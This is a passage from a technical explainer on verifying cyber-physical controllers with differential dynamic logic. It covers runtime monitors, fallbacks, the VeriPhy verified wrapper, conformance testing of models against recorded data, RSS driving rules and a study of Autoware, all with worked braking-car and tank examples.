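- The new reading places that value between x̂⁺ − Δ and x̂⁺ + Δ, so x must also lie between x̂⁺ − f⁺t⁺ − Δ and x̂⁺ − f⁺t⁺ + Δ.

A suitable x exists exactly when the two ranges for it overlap. Both ranges have width 2Δ, so they overlap if their centres are at most 2Δ apart:

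```
|x̂⁺ − x̂ − f⁺t⁺| ≤ 2Δ
```

(For a nearly empty tank, x ≥ 0 restricts the choice further.) With Δ = 0.05 litres, the new reading may differ from the prediction by up to 0.1 litres.

The same approach works for a quantity that can't be measured. If the valve has no flow meter but always delivers within 0.1 litres per second of the commanded flow, the monitor checks whether some flow in that range explains the change in level. With perfect level readings, the condition becomes |x⁺ − x − f⁺t⁺| ≤ 0.1t⁺. The flow may fluctuate during the cycle, since only its average affects the final level.

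The theorem for inexact readings also requires the sensor to stay within its stated error and the controller to keep every level compatible with the reading safe, both now and at the next sample. The second requirement greatly reduces the flow the controller may order. If the reading is 9.8 litres, the true level may be 9.85. The next reading may be 0.05 above the true level at that time, and the monitor will then have to consider true levels 0.05 above that reading. The controller has to leave room for all three errors, so it may order at most (10 − 9.8 − 0.15)/0.5 = 0.1 litres per second. Allowing only for the error in the current reading would have permitted 0.3.

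**Slow drift.** Comparing only the last two readings can miss a gradual fault. Suppose the valve is closed but leaks 0.1 litres per second into the tank, and the readings happen to be exact: 5.00, 5.05, 5.10 and 5.15 litres. Each reading is 0.05 litres above the last, within the tolerance of 0.1, so the alarm never sounds however long the leak lasts. Mitsch and Platzer calculate that the undetected deviation can reach 2Δ(n + 1) after n steps.

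Their remedy is a rolling estimate, which carries forward the range of true levels still possible. The first reading allows 4.95 to 5.05 litres. The valve is closed, so the model predicts no change, and the second reading narrows the range to 5.00–5.05. The third leaves only 5.05. The fourth requires at least 5.10, so no true level remains possible, and the monitor raises an alarm 1.5 s after the first reading. A separate theorem shows that this monitor also preserves the loop invariant, provided that the estimate never becomes wider and the controller keeps every level in it safe.

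*Predictive Zonotope Reduction* (2026) reports that most tools that monitor streams of sensor data do not explicitly model measurement uncertainty, so their verdicts may be overconfident. It also reports that an extension that represents uncertainty by intervals is overly pessimistic. An interval loses no information for a single level sensor, but separate intervals for related quantities, such as position and speed, ignore the connection between them and include combinations that could never occur.

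### How well the monitors work in published tests

Mitsch and Platzer generated controller monitors for the tank and for three earlier dL case studies. KeYmaera X needed no human help.

| Controller monitor | Arithmetic and logical operators | Time to generate |
|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 12 | 0.3 s |
| Adaptive cruise control | 78 | 3.3 s |
| Robot avoiding obstacles | 108 | 23.4 s |
| Motorway speed limits | 163 | 2.1 s |

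These formulas are short enough for any car's computer. Model monitors are longer because they include the physics. The tank's model monitor has 58 operators, and the older prover KeYmaera produced one with 19,850 for the speed-limit model. Prediction monitors, the only kind that can prevent an accident caused by faulty physics, have the least published evidence. The evaluation included only one, for the tank, and deriving it took 31 manual steps because KeYmaera X did not yet support the inequalities it needs.

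They also simulated a tank with capacity 1 and a cycle of 2 s. At 4 s the controller chose an unsafe inflow, which the controller monitor blocked, and the fallback drained the tank instead. From 12 s to 14 s a disturbance added 0.05 per second to the inflow. The controller monitor could not detect this, but the model monitor did at 14 s, and the fallback drained the tank again. The tank did not overflow this time because the disturbance was small.

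The 2018 evaluation measured how often monitors are right when random disturbances act on a simulated system. With perfect sensors, the monitors classified every step correctly. With inexact sensors they made some mistakes:

| Simulated system | Operators, perfect sensors | Operators, inexact sensors | Steps without an alarm that were in fact fine | Fine steps that caused no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
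| Water tank | 19 | 100 | 94% | 93% |
| Train control | 74 | 206 | 100% | 98% |
| Aircraft avoiding another | 46 | 169 | 100% | 81% |

The aircraft figures come from only five runs of 15 cycles each. For a robot with inexact sensors, the monitor grew to 10,980 operators and took about half an hour to generate, and Mitsch and Platzer did not simulate it. None of these tests involved a physical machine, so they show that the method is practical to compute but not how often a real car or robot would deviate from its model. Engineers continue to combine model verification with runtime monitoring, as in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*.

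### After an alarm

Platzer's lecture assigns a different response to each part of the safety formula. If the precondition does not hold at the start, the machine stays switched off. If the controller monitor fails, a fallback overrides the controller's decision. If the model monitor fails, the machine uses the best fallback available. The guarantees for these responses differ greatly in strength.

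A rejected decision has had no physical effect yet. Mitsch and Platzer define a fallback controller as one that makes only decisions the verified controller allows. They prove that replacing the rejected decision with one of these preserves the loop invariant through the next cycle, as long as the physics follows the model.

When the model monitor's check fails, the physical system has already behaved in a way the model excludes. A second theorem covers this case, but it assumes that the fallback starts from the last state that fitted the model, before the deviation, and that the physics follows the model from then on. A real machine cannot return to that state. The theorem therefore shows that intervening earlier would have worked in the model, but it does not guarantee that intervening after the deviation will work in reality.

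The car with weak brakes starts to brake at 20 m/s with 45 m of room, and the model monitor's check fails 0.1 s later. The car now has 43.02 m of room but needs 48.02 m to stop. Its fallback is to brake, which it is already doing, and the proof that braking is enough assumes a deceleration of 5 m/s². The early alarm helps only if the car can do something else, such as steer around the obstacle, and the braking model doesn't include steering.

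A proof can still apply after an alarm if the alarm uses a stricter bound than the proof. Engineers could prove the controller and the fallback safe for brakes that deliver at least 4 m/s², but set the alarm to go off as soon as the measured deceleration falls below 5 m/s². The car would then still fit its verified model when the alarm sounds, and could stop safely and wait for repair. However, the controller would have to allow for the longer stopping distance that weaker brakes require.

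A failed check also breaks the chain of passed checks that the model monitor's theorem depends on. A new chain can begin in any state that satisfies the precondition, so a tank that has drained to 9 litres could return to normal control. If the valve still delivers too much, the check will fail again in the next cycle. Mitsch and Platzer take frequent violations as a sign that the model needs revision.

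### False alarms

Many deviations from the model are harmless. Platzer gives the example of a bouncing ball that is proved never to rise above its starting height. The proof assumes for convenience that the ball loses no energy when it bounces. A real ball loses energy and bounces lower each time, which makes it safer than the model, but it still violates the monitors.

A monitor that is usually right can still raise false alarms often. In the train simulation, 2% of the harmless steps caused an alarm. At that rate, a car that runs ten checks a second would have a false alarm every five seconds on average. These alarms may be dangerous as well as annoying, since a car that brakes hard on a motorway for no reason can be hit from behind. The braking car's model contains no following traffic, so every such stop is safe under its theorem.

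Engineers could wait for several failed checks in a row before triggering the fallback. This filters out isolated errors, but waiting two more cycles at 20 m/s takes the car another 4 m towards the obstacle. The proof has to include that delay in T.

Widening the model is usually better, because it removes the alarm and the theorem still applies. For example, the tank in the fourth row of the earlier table, which received 0.4 litres per second instead of 0.3, passes a monitor derived from a model that allows a flow error of 0.1.

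An appendix to the 2018 paper goes further and drops the exact motion from the monitor. Mitsch and Platzer developed this for differential equations with no usable solution. The monitor checks only the differential invariants from the safety proof, the conditions that the proof needed the motion to satisfy. For the braking car, a suitable condition while it brakes is

```
(v⁺)² + 2Bx⁺ ≤ v² + 2Bx
```

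This is enough to preserve v² ≤ 2B(m − x), since m does not change. Suppose x = 0 and v = 20 m/s, which makes the right-hand side 400. If air drag makes the car slow down at 5.3 m/s², the left-hand side is 398.8 after 0.1 s and the car passes. It would fail the exact monitor, even though the extra drag makes it safer. If the brakes provide 4 m/s², which is dangerous, the left-hand side reaches 404.0 and the car fails.

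### Systems with no safe action to fall back on

The car can always brake and the tank can always close its valve, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. In the flight example from the 2018 paper, one aircraft has to avoid another that flies in a straight line. It may fly straight on or enter a circle, and each option has a test that must pass first. Both aircraft fly at speed 1.

If the other aircraft is directly ahead and flying towards the first, both tests fail at any distance. A controller monitor would reject either decision, and no fallback exists, because a fallback may use only decisions that the verified controller allows. The safety formula is still valid. Its precondition requires only that the two aircraft are not in the same place, and the model has no run from the head-on position in which any time passes, so the formula is vacuously true there.

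Engineers can look for this gap before they rely on a monitor, by trying to prove

```
J → ⟨ctrl⟩ true
```

which means that at least one decision passes its test in every state that satisfies the loop invariant. The formula holds for the braking car, because braking has no test, and for the tank, because f = 0 is allowed whenever the tank is not overfull. It is false for the aircraft. To repair the design, the engineer has to add a manoeuvre that works head-on, or strengthen the precondition and the controller so that the aircraft never gets into such a position.

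Even when a system can always stop, stopping is a safe fallback only in the sense defined by the safety condition. For example, a car that stops on a level crossing can satisfy x ≤ m even though a train could hit it.

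## Carrying the proof down to code and machine arithmetic

The monitors and fallbacks described so far are formulas about real numbers, which no processor computes with. Suppose the braking car's software stores speeds in millimetres per second as 32-bit integers, which go up to about 2.147 billion. At 46.4 m/s (167 km/h), v² is 2.153 billion. On a typical processor this wraps round to about −2.142 billion, which makes the right-hand side of the controller's test negative. The test then allows the car to accelerate with one metre of room, although it needs 222 m. The dL proof is still correct, because v² is never negative in the model.

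A model also leaves open choices that a program has to make. The two-line car may accelerate or brake whenever the test passes, but its software has to pick one.

*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) describes an automatic pipeline of the same name that closes both gaps. The pipeline turns a model with a finished safety proof into machine code, and each step has its own proof.

### A verified wrapper around untrusted code

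The example is a robot that drives down a corridor towards an obstacle at distance d. It is slow enough for the model to let it set its speed v directly, up to a maximum V:

```
ctrl  ≡ (?d ≥ TV; v := *; ?0 ≤ v ≤ V) ∪ v := 0
plant ≡ t := 0; {d' = −v, t' = 1 & t ≤ T}
```

VeriPhy does not compile this controller, which leaves the speed open. It generates a wrapper around an ordinary control program, which engineers can write in any language and nobody has to verify. After checking the precondition once, the wrapper repeats five steps:

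1. It asks the control program for a speed v⁺.
2. It evaluates the controller monitor, which requires either d ≥ TV and 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V, or v⁺ = 0. If the monitor fails, the wrapper replaces v⁺ by the fallback, which is to stop.
3. It sends the speed to the motors.
4. It reads the distance and the clock.
5. It evaluates a plant monitor, the part of a model monitor that covers the physics, and stores the new readings.

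To tolerate slight sensor noise, the plant monitor checks only the time limit and the invariant from the safety proof:

```
0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ T  ∧  d⁺ ≥ v(T − t⁺)
```

The robot must have enough room left to drive at its current speed for the rest of the cycle. With a cycle time of T = 0.22 s and a speed of v = 25 cm/s, a distance reading taken 0.2 s into the cycle must be at least 0.5 cm. The distance to an obstacle could therefore drop from 75 cm to 10 cm without causing an alarm. This check is enough for the proof because the next decision uses the new distance.

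### Intervals and three truth values

To evaluate these conditions, the wrapper represents each quantity by two 32-bit integers, a lower and an upper bound. To add two quantities, it adds the lower bounds and the upper bounds separately. It does each operation in 64 bits, where it cannot overflow, and replaces any result that does not fit in 32 bits with a special value for infinity.

A comparison between intervals can be true, false or unknown. Suppose the controller may continue only if the distance is at least 100:

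| Bounds on the distance | Is it at least 100? | What the wrapper does |
|---|---|---|
| 101 to 103 | True | Passes the command on |
| 99 to 101 | Unknown | Uses the fallback |
| 96 to 98 | False | Uses the fallback |

Bohrer and colleagues prove that whenever the interval calculation gives "true" or "false", the formula about real numbers has the same truth value. They prove nothing about "unknown", but no such proof is needed because the verified version of the wrapper allows the fallback in every cycle, whether or not the command was acceptable. The wrapper can therefore always use the fallback when the result is "unknown".

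Suppose the braking car's speed is between 19.9 and 20.1 m/s and its distance to the obstacle is between 42.9 and 43.1 m. It then needs between 42.401 and 43.229 m of room. This range overlaps the range of possible distances, so the car brakes, even if the true values are 20 m/s and 43 m and the exact test would pass. Overflow also makes the car brake. Above 46.3 m/s the test can no longer come out true, so at 46.4 m/s the car brakes instead of accelerating towards the obstacle. A faster car therefore needs coarser units. The robot doesn't have this problem, since it measures distance in micrometres and 75 cm fits into 20 bits.

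Exact equality is a poor test for any such program. Abou El Wafa and Platzer exclude controller tests of the form ?x = v from the strict programs of their robust logic, because confirming that two real numbers are equal would require checking infinitely many decimal places. They suggest a test such as ?(v − 0.1 < x < v + 0.1) instead.

A different approach is to include the imprecision in the safety proof. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) does this by treating errors in sensing, computation and actuation as an opponent's moves in a game.

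### The end-to-end theorem

VeriPhy writes the wrapper in CakeML, a programming language whose compiler comes with a proof that the machine code behaves like the source code. Combining this proof with the earlier ones gives a theorem about the executable. Under the following premises, the robot's real state satisfies the safety condition each time the wrapper has read the sensors and the plant monitor has passed.

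| Premise | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The model is safe | The dL proof |
| The sensor drivers return the true values | Calibration and testing |
| The motors do what the wrapper tells them | Calibration and testing |
| Each cycle finishes within T | The plant monitor checks this afterwards, using the robot's clock |
| The control program cannot change the wrapper's memory | Isolation by the operating system, which the proof assumes |
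| The wrapper does not run out of memory | Nothing, but the program exits with an error if it does |
| The physics complies with the model | The plant monitor |

The generated code receives each sensor reading as a single number and treats it as exact, even though its arithmetic works with intervals. Bohrer and colleagues note that a driver could in principle supply two bounds instead. Until one does, someone has to account for sensor error by hand, by subtracting a safety margin from the reading.

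If the plant monitor's check fails or its result is unknown, the program leaves its control loop, reports a violation, and then hands control to code the engineer supplied. This code may brake, but it has no proof. The theorem guarantees only that the program reports the violation at the first failed check.

### Tests on a small robot

Bohrer and colleagues ran the wrapper on a GoPiGo3, an inexpensive robot controlled by a Raspberry Pi computer. Its top speed is 25 cm/s, and its laser sensor measures distance to within 3 cm. A control cycle took between 180 and 220 ms, mostly because the sensor's driver was written in Python. The team set T to 220 ms, which left no margin above the longest cycle.

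The robot started 75 cm from an obstacle and drove towards it at 10, 15, 20 or 25 cm/s. One control program stopped in time and never triggered the controller monitor. Another was designed to jump to full speed near the obstacle. The monitor rejected that command, the fallback took over about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm away. The robot also stopped in time when the obstacle moved towards it, and followed when the obstacle moved away.

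In simulation, small disturbances caused no alarm, while large ones and an obstacle that attacked the robot violated the plant monitor. The paper's text reports that best-effort braking then kept the robot safe, but the plot's caption describes these cases as collisions caused by the environment. The theorem allows either outcome.

These tests support the claim that the code is fast and precise enough for a real machine. They also show that the premises hold only approximately. One premise is that drivers return true values, but the sensor misses an obstacle about 6% of the time. In the model the robot stops instantly, whereas the real robot needs about 2.5 cm to stop from full speed, a distance the team included in the sensor reading.

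### A simulated car that often left its model

In *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019) applied VeriPhy to a car that accelerates and steers. The car follows a path of lines and arcs between waypoints, with a tolerance of 1 m, and must be within the speed limits at each waypoint. The proof assumes perfect sensing. They tested the monitors in AirSim, a driving simulator whose physics is more complicated than the model's.

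The controller monitor rejected at most 4.7% of decisions. The plant monitor failed much more often:

| Driver | Medium turns | Tight turns, low speed | Wide curves, high speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth steering, slowest version | 8% | 4% | 66% |
| Smooth steering, fastest version | 14% | 11% | 66% |
| Hard left or hard right only | 37% | 19% | Did not finish |
| Amateur human | 41% | 21% | 48% |

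The car never violated the safety condition. Bohrer and colleagues conclude that the formal guarantees apply most of the time, which fits the smooth controllers on the first two tracks. But on the wide curves, where the car averaged 29.5 m/s, the physics check failed about two times in three. The theorem therefore does not cover most of that drive, and its safe outcome is evidence about the simulator and the fallback braking. Engineers can also use the failure rates to see which controller stays closest to the model and at what speed the model stops being adequate.

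### What remains in the trusted base

A machine-checked proof moves trust to the software that checks it. For VeriPhy, Bohrer and colleagues list these parts of the trusted base, the components that must be correct although nobody has proved them so:

- **Two general-purpose provers.** Isabelle/HOL and HOL4 have cores of about 12,000 lines. The team translated some definitions from one to the other by hand, so a slip could make the two halves of the proof concern slightly different things.
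- **The parser** that reads proofs exported from KeYmaera X.
- **The solvers for real arithmetic.** The proof that the braking car's invariant implies x ≤ m, for example, ends in a purely arithmetical claim, which KeYmaera X passes to an external program such as Mathematica or Z3. The exported proof records the answer without a justification.
- **Memory isolation** between the wrapper and the control program.

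A second checker, which the team verified in Isabelle/HOL, checks the proof exported from KeYmaera X step by step, so a false theorem would go undetected only if both programs accepted it. This check took 6.5 s for the robot. But the second checker also assumes that the solver's arithmetic results are correct, so it does not protect against a faulty solver. Solvers that produce checkable proofs exist, but in 2018 they were too slow for this use.

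In addition to the items on this list, the guarantee depends on the drivers and the hardware. If a driver returned the clock reading instead of the distance, the guarantee would no longer hold, even though every proof in the chain would still pass checking.

### Certificates for numerical solutions

The braking car's motion has a simple exact solution. Many other systems have none, so engineers use numerical tools that enclose all possible motions in a region and check that it avoids the unsafe states. Any safety argument that relies on such a tool must include it in the trusted base. In *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability*, Qian and Platzer (2026) remove the need to trust the tool by having it produce a certificate that a separate program can check.

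The certificate divides the motion into short time steps. For each step it gives a polynomial that approximates the motion and an interval for the error. One example in the paper is x' = x², with a starting value z between 1 and 1.25, over 1/8 of a time unit:

1. The proposed polynomial is z + z²t, with an error of at most 1/8 in either direction.
2. The checker assumes that the motion stays within these bounds and calculates from the differential equation how far it could then move away from the polynomial.
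3. The answer is between −3/64 and 21/256, which is strictly inside the proposed bounds.
4. The motion starts inside the bounds and can never reach their edge, so the bounds are correct.

The next step must then start from a set that contains every possible end point of the current step. Qian and Platzer prove that whenever a certificate passes such a check with some margin, dL's existing axioms are enough to prove the enclosure.

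They extracted 17 certificates from three established tools and wrote a checker in the theorem prover Lean. The checker accepted all eight from Ariadne and rejected all nine from Flow* and JuliaReach. The rejections led to examples of wrong enclosures, although a rejection alone does not prove that an enclosure is wrong. Flow* reported a system as safe even though one of its motions exceeds the limit by about 0.00000005, and an upper bound from the solver that JuliaReach uses was too low by about 0.0000018. Errors of this size are harmless on a road, but users cannot tell from the output that they occurred or how large other errors might be.

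The Lean checker verified the largest certificate, which has 134,888 steps, in about half an hour. A version inside KeYmaera X took almost nine minutes for the first ten of those steps because it sends its arithmetic to the external solvers. The Lean version uses verified floating-point arithmetic instead of those solvers, but it runs as compiled code, so its result depends on Lean's compiler being correct. Both versions cover polynomial differential equations over a limited time, without a controller. Proving the safety of a control loop that runs indefinitely still requires a loop invariant.

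### Why one simulation step size is not enough

*The Complete Proof Theory of Hybrid Systems* (Platzer 2012) proves that dL, with one additional axiom, can derive every valid formula from valid formulas about discrete programs, which have assignments and loops but no differential equations. Although interval arithmetic can stand in for real numbers, this theorem does not by itself justify replacing the differential equations with a program that advances the car in small steps.

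The additional axiom replaces x' = f(x) by the loop (x := x + h·f(x))*, which is Euler's method with step size h. For a condition F made of strict inequalities, it amounts to this:

```
[x' = f(x)]F  ↔  for every duration t
                 there are a margin ε > 0 and a step size h₀ > 0 such that
                 for every h with 0 < h < h₀,
                 the loop stays inside F by at least ε until time t
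```

Further rules reduce conditions such as x ≤ m to slightly wider strict inequalities. A proof has to cover every duration and all sufficiently small step sizes, not just the single duration and step size that a simulation tries. The theorem also takes the formulas about discrete programs as given, and no algorithm can decide all of them.

Platzer uses motion around a circle, x' = y and y' = −x, to show what goes wrong without these conditions. The true motion keeps x² + y² constant, but each Euler step of size h multiplies it by 1 + h², so the simulated point spirals outwards. If x² + y² starts at 1, the true motion always satisfies x² + y² < 1.1, but a simulation with h = 0.01 violates this bound after 9.5 time units, and one with h = 0.001 after 95. No single step size works for all durations, so the axiom lets h₀ depend on t.

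The opposite mistake, accepting a false claim, is more dangerous. Suppose the point starts at x = 1, y = 0, and the claim is that x² + y² > 1 whenever x ≤ 0. The claim holds in every Euler simulation, however small the step size h, but it is false because the true value is exactly 1. The margin ε in the axiom excludes this case because the simulated values come arbitrarily close to 1 as h shrinks.

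An error bound can justify a particular step size, but the general bound in the paper grows exponentially with time. For the circle, the bound is h(eᵗ − 1)/2, where h is the step size. With h = 0.001, it is less than 0.001 after one time unit but about 11 after ten, which is useless for a circle of radius 1.

For the braking car, the result can depend on the order of two lines of code. Braking from 20 m/s at 5 m/s², the car stops in 40 m. With time steps of 0.1 s, a program that updates the position before the speed calculates 41 m, and one that updates the speed first calculates 39 m. If the obstacle is 39.5 m away, the second program predicts a safe stop, but the real car hits the obstacle at 2.2 m/s.

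## Comparing the model with recorded behaviour and deployed controllers

A verified calculation of a car's motion can be no more accurate than the numbers in its differential equations, which come from measurements. Model validation compares a model with recordings of the machine. One recorded run that the model doesn't allow is enough to refute the transfer condition. Finitely many recordings can't prove the condition, but they can put an upper bound on how often the machine is likely to violate it.

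### Validating the braking car

For the braking car, the work has five steps:

1. Write down the operating conditions, such as wet and dry tarmac and slopes of up to 5%. Every later number holds only under these conditions.
2. Estimate each constant together with a bound on its error.
3. Evaluate the model's conditions on logs that played no part in the estimates.
4. Look for runs that the model does not allow, by testing hot brakes, worn pads and full loads instead of waiting for ordinary driving to produce them.
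5. Revise the model and prove it again. If only the value of B was wrong, the old theorem still applies, because B is a symbol in it, and engineers just change the number in the controller. If the brakes turn out to respond gradually, the plant needs a new equation and a new proof.

Estimating a constant from tests can take thousands of measurements. Suppose engineers record 59 emergency stops and use the weakest deceleration as B. The chance that all 59 fall among the strongest 95% of stops is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%, so the engineers can be about 95% confident that at most one stop in twenty is weaker than their B. One in twenty is a poor bound for brakes, and reaching one in a thousand at the same confidence takes about 3,000 stops. The calculation assumes that the test stops are a random sample of the stops the car will later make, so 3,000 stops on a dry track provide no bound for rain.

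*Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) reports eight stops with a real car brake on a test bench, all from the equivalent of 100 km/h and with the same commanded pressure. The brake's temperature and surface varied, and some tests involved water or corrosion. A model that used one set of constants for six of the stops had a mean-square pressure error nearly eight times that of the worst model with constants for a single stop.

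They then let each constant vary within a range just large enough for the model to enclose all six recordings. The widened model also enclosed the two stops they had held back. This is encouraging, but Lützow and colleagues say that a useful guarantee would need many more tests and more varied pressure commands. Their formula guarantees that the model covers, on average, at least 1 − p/(n + 1) of future tests, where p is the number of fitted parameters and n is the number of tests. With six parameters and six tests, that is only about 14%.

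A measurement can also change a proof's constants. On the bench, the hydraulic unit took 0.14 s to respond to a command. If the baseline car had this unit and a 0.1 s cycle, T would have to be 0.24 s, and the car would need 46.8 m of room at 20 m/s instead of 42.8 m.

If a manufacturer changes a part, old recordings may no longer represent the brake. Engineers can use their judgement to widen the ranges in the meantime, but they regain the statistical guarantee only after measuring the new part.

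### Conformance and how to test it

Conformance is another name for the transfer condition, under which the model allows everything the machine does. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, distinguish three versions of this relation, from weakest to strongest:

| Relation | What the model must be able to reproduce |
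|---|---|
| Reachset conformance | Each output of the machine, at the time it occurs |
| Trace conformance | Each whole sequence of outputs |
| Simulation conformance | Each whole sequence of outputs and internal states |

Suppose that in a model of a car, the brakes deliver a constant deceleration between 4.5 and 5.5 m/s² throughout each stop. From 20 m/s, the model allows speeds of 14.5 to 15.5 m/s after one second and 9 to 11 m/s after two. A real car brakes at 5.5 m/s² for one second, then its brakes fade to 4.5 m/s². Its recorded speeds, 14.5 and 10 m/s, are both within the allowed ranges. But no single run of the model contains both, because in the model a car that slows to 14.5 m/s after one second must slow to 9 m/s after two. The recorded speeds therefore pass a reachset conformance test but fail a trace conformance test.

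For a condition like x ≤ m, the weakest relation, reachset conformance, is enough. If the model's possible positions include all the car's real positions at every moment, and no possible position is past the obstacle, the car isn't past it either. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) describes reachset conformance as necessary and sufficient for transferring safety properties. The model monitor is stricter because it checks every change of state. This is close to how Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff test for simulation conformance.

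To test conformance with reachable sets, engineers take a recorded initial state and the recorded commands, use software to compute the set of outputs that the model could produce at each sampling time, and check whether the measurement lies inside. One measurement outside the set refutes conformance. Engineers can also use the recorded data to find the smallest uncertainty in the model for which the sets enclose all the measurements. *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (2024) does this for a hybrid model, using measurements from real robots.

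Reachability software usually computes a set somewhat larger than the model's true reachable set. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* states that safety transfers only if the verification uses the same approximation as the conformance test, or a looser one. A dL proof concerns the model's exact runs, so a measurement outside the true set but inside the computed one would pass the conformance test even though the dL theorem doesn't cover it.

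For data beyond the recordings, Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff prove a bound that needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. If a method fits d parameters to n independent test runs, then

```
P(at least 1 − ε of future runs conform)  ≥  1 − Σ (n choose i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ,   i = 0, …, d − 1
```

For d = 1, the right-hand side is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, the same calculation as for the 59 stops. More parameters require more data. For a pendulum model with five parameters, 500 runs are enough to be almost certain that at least 95% of future runs conform. Raising the 95% to 98% takes about 1,160 runs.

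One test of the bound used a simulated pendulum 5% longer than the one in the model. In 2,400 repetitions, the true coverage fell below the 99% confidence bound five times, while the theorem permits about 24.

### Monitors as test oracles

A test needs an oracle, which is a rule for deciding whether the system passed. "No collision" is a weak oracle for a car, because a bad controller can avoid a collision by luck. Strauss and Mitsch (2023) instead use ModelPlex monitors as the oracle in *Slow Down, Move Over*, a study of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS is a set of driving rules that Mobileye uses as a basis for its self-driving cars.

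Its main rule sets a minimum distance to the car in front. In the letters of the braking car, with w for the front car's speed and C for its strongest possible braking, the distance is

```
vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B − w²/2C
```

or zero if this is negative. For a stationary car in front, it is the braking car's test. Strauss and Mitsch proved in KeYmaera X that a following car avoids a collision if it brakes at B or harder whenever the gap is too small. They proved a similar rule for two cars that approach each other in the same lane. They also proved that both distances are minimal, because starting even slightly closer makes a collision possible. RSS also has rules for sideways movement, which they left for later.

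In a simulation, the monitor's result and the outcome together help to locate a fault:

| | No collision | Collision |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | The run agrees with the model | The model itself is wrong |
| Alarm | The run left the model, harmlessly this time | The controller or the physics left the model |

A collision without an alarm is possible only if the model has no valid safety proof or the monitor does not check the whole model. This makes the method useful for debugging a model before anyone has proved the model safe.

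In one test by Strauss and Mitsch, a faulty controller let the rear car accelerate for one cycle too long. The monitor raised an alarm before the crash, when braking would still have prevented it. The failed condition also showed which branch of the model the controller had violated. Strauss and Mitsch chose this scenario by hand to provoke the fault, and they note that finding subtler bugs would require an extensive search.

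### When a car does not know the road

Philip Koopman and colleagues criticise rules like RSS because a real car applies them without knowing the friction, the slope or how hard other cars can brake. The proofs by Strauss and Mitsch take B and C as given, so they do not resolve this objection.

Road conditions can greatly increase the gap a car needs. Suppose two cars travel at 20 m/s and the front car can brake at 8 m/s². With the baseline values for the rear car, RSS requires a gap of 17.8 m. If the front car brakes on dry tarmac while the rear car is on a wet patch that allows only 4 m/s², the rear car needs 28.0 m. At a gap of 17.8 m, it would hit the front car at about 9 m/s. A 5% downhill slope under both cars raises the required gap from 17.8 m to 20.8 m.

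One response is to always assume bad conditions. If the rear car might have only 2 m/s² of braking, as on ice, it has to stay 79 m behind, and other drivers would constantly move into the gap. No other rule can safely shorten this distance, because the RSS distance is already the minimum for the given constants. The car can drive closer only if it has more information about the road, such as friction estimates or a map of gradients.

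Strauss and Mitsch cite work that extends RSS to slopes and varying road conditions. They explain that they leave tyre friction out of their own model because including it would make the proof harder, since the equations of motion would no longer have a convenient exact solution. This is a good reason to start with the simple model, but Koopman's objection still applies to any car whose B is a guess.

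### Autoware in two simulators

Daisuke Ishii's *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (October 2026) is among the most detailed comparisons of a dL model with working driving software. It examines part of Autoware, which is used in research and in real vehicles. This component receives a planned path as a series of waypoints and calculates steering and acceleration.

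A faithful model of this component contains trigonometric functions and complicated speed control, which make proofs difficult. Ishii therefore proved properties of a simpler model, adapted from the waypoint-following car by Bohrer and colleagues:

```
ctrl  ≡ k := *; ?Feas; a := *; ?Go
plant ≡ t := 0; {x' = v(ky − 1), y' = −vkx, v' = a, t' = 1 & t ≤ T ∧ v ≥ 0}
```

Here (x, y) is the position of the target waypoint relative to the car, and k is the curvature of the car's path. The controller may choose any curvature and acceleration that pass two tests, Feas and Go. Feas requires the target to lie close to the arc the car is following. Go requires the acceleration to be within limits and the car to have enough distance to reach the target speed.

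Ishii proved two properties in KeYmaera X:

- **Safety.** The car always stays close to an arc through the target, and if it comes within a distance ε of the target, its speed is in the required range.
- **Liveness.** From any reachable state in which the car is moving and the target is ahead, some sequence of control decisions brings the car to the target at the right speed.

Neither property concerns collisions. The liveness property also guarantees only that a suitable sequence exists, and Autoware's controller might choose a different one.

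Ishii generated 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo and ran each in two simulators, with no physical car. The lightweight simulator uses the same simplified vehicle motion that the faithful model assumes, while AWSIM uses a physics engine. Planning or control failures left 7 tasks without logs in the lightweight simulator and 19 in AWSIM.

A script divided the logs into windows. A new window began at every 50th step and lasted until the car reached the waypoint it was targeting when the window began. For each window, the script checked the model's initial condition once, and checked Feas and Go at every step. It then checked separately whether the car had reached the target, within tolerances for position and speed.

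The table gives the results as percentages of all windows. "Conditions" means Feas and Go, and the last four columns include only windows that met the initial condition.

| Simulator | Tolerances | Bad start | Conditions met, target reached | Conditions met, target missed | Conditions violated, target reached | Conditions violated, target missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler | 0.2 m, 0.8 m/s | 9.4% | 83.9% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 5.7% |
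| AWSIM | 0.2 m, 0.8 m/s | 11.2% | 77.3% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 10.3% |
| Simpler | 0.05 m, 0.8 m/s | 9.5% | 63.9% | 0.0% | 6.6% | 20.1% |
| AWSIM | 0.05 m, 0.8 m/s | 12.7% | 43.7% | 0.0% | 3.8% | 39.8% |

The conditions predicted success well. At the wider tolerances, when a window with a valid start violated them, the car then missed its target 84% of the time in the simpler simulator and 90% of the time in AWSIM. Ishii tried 42 combinations of tolerances, and the car never missed its target in a window that met all the conditions. The liveness theorem does not imply this result, so it is evidence about Autoware's controller as well as the model.

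The study does not check most of the physics. Ishii proves that the simple model allows everything the faithful one does, as long as the initial condition, Feas and Go hold, but both models make the same assumptions about how a car moves. No condition compares the car's recorded motion with the differential equations, as a full model monitor would. A skidding car would be detected only if it drifted far enough from its arc to violate Feas, or ran out of distance to adjust its speed and violated Go.

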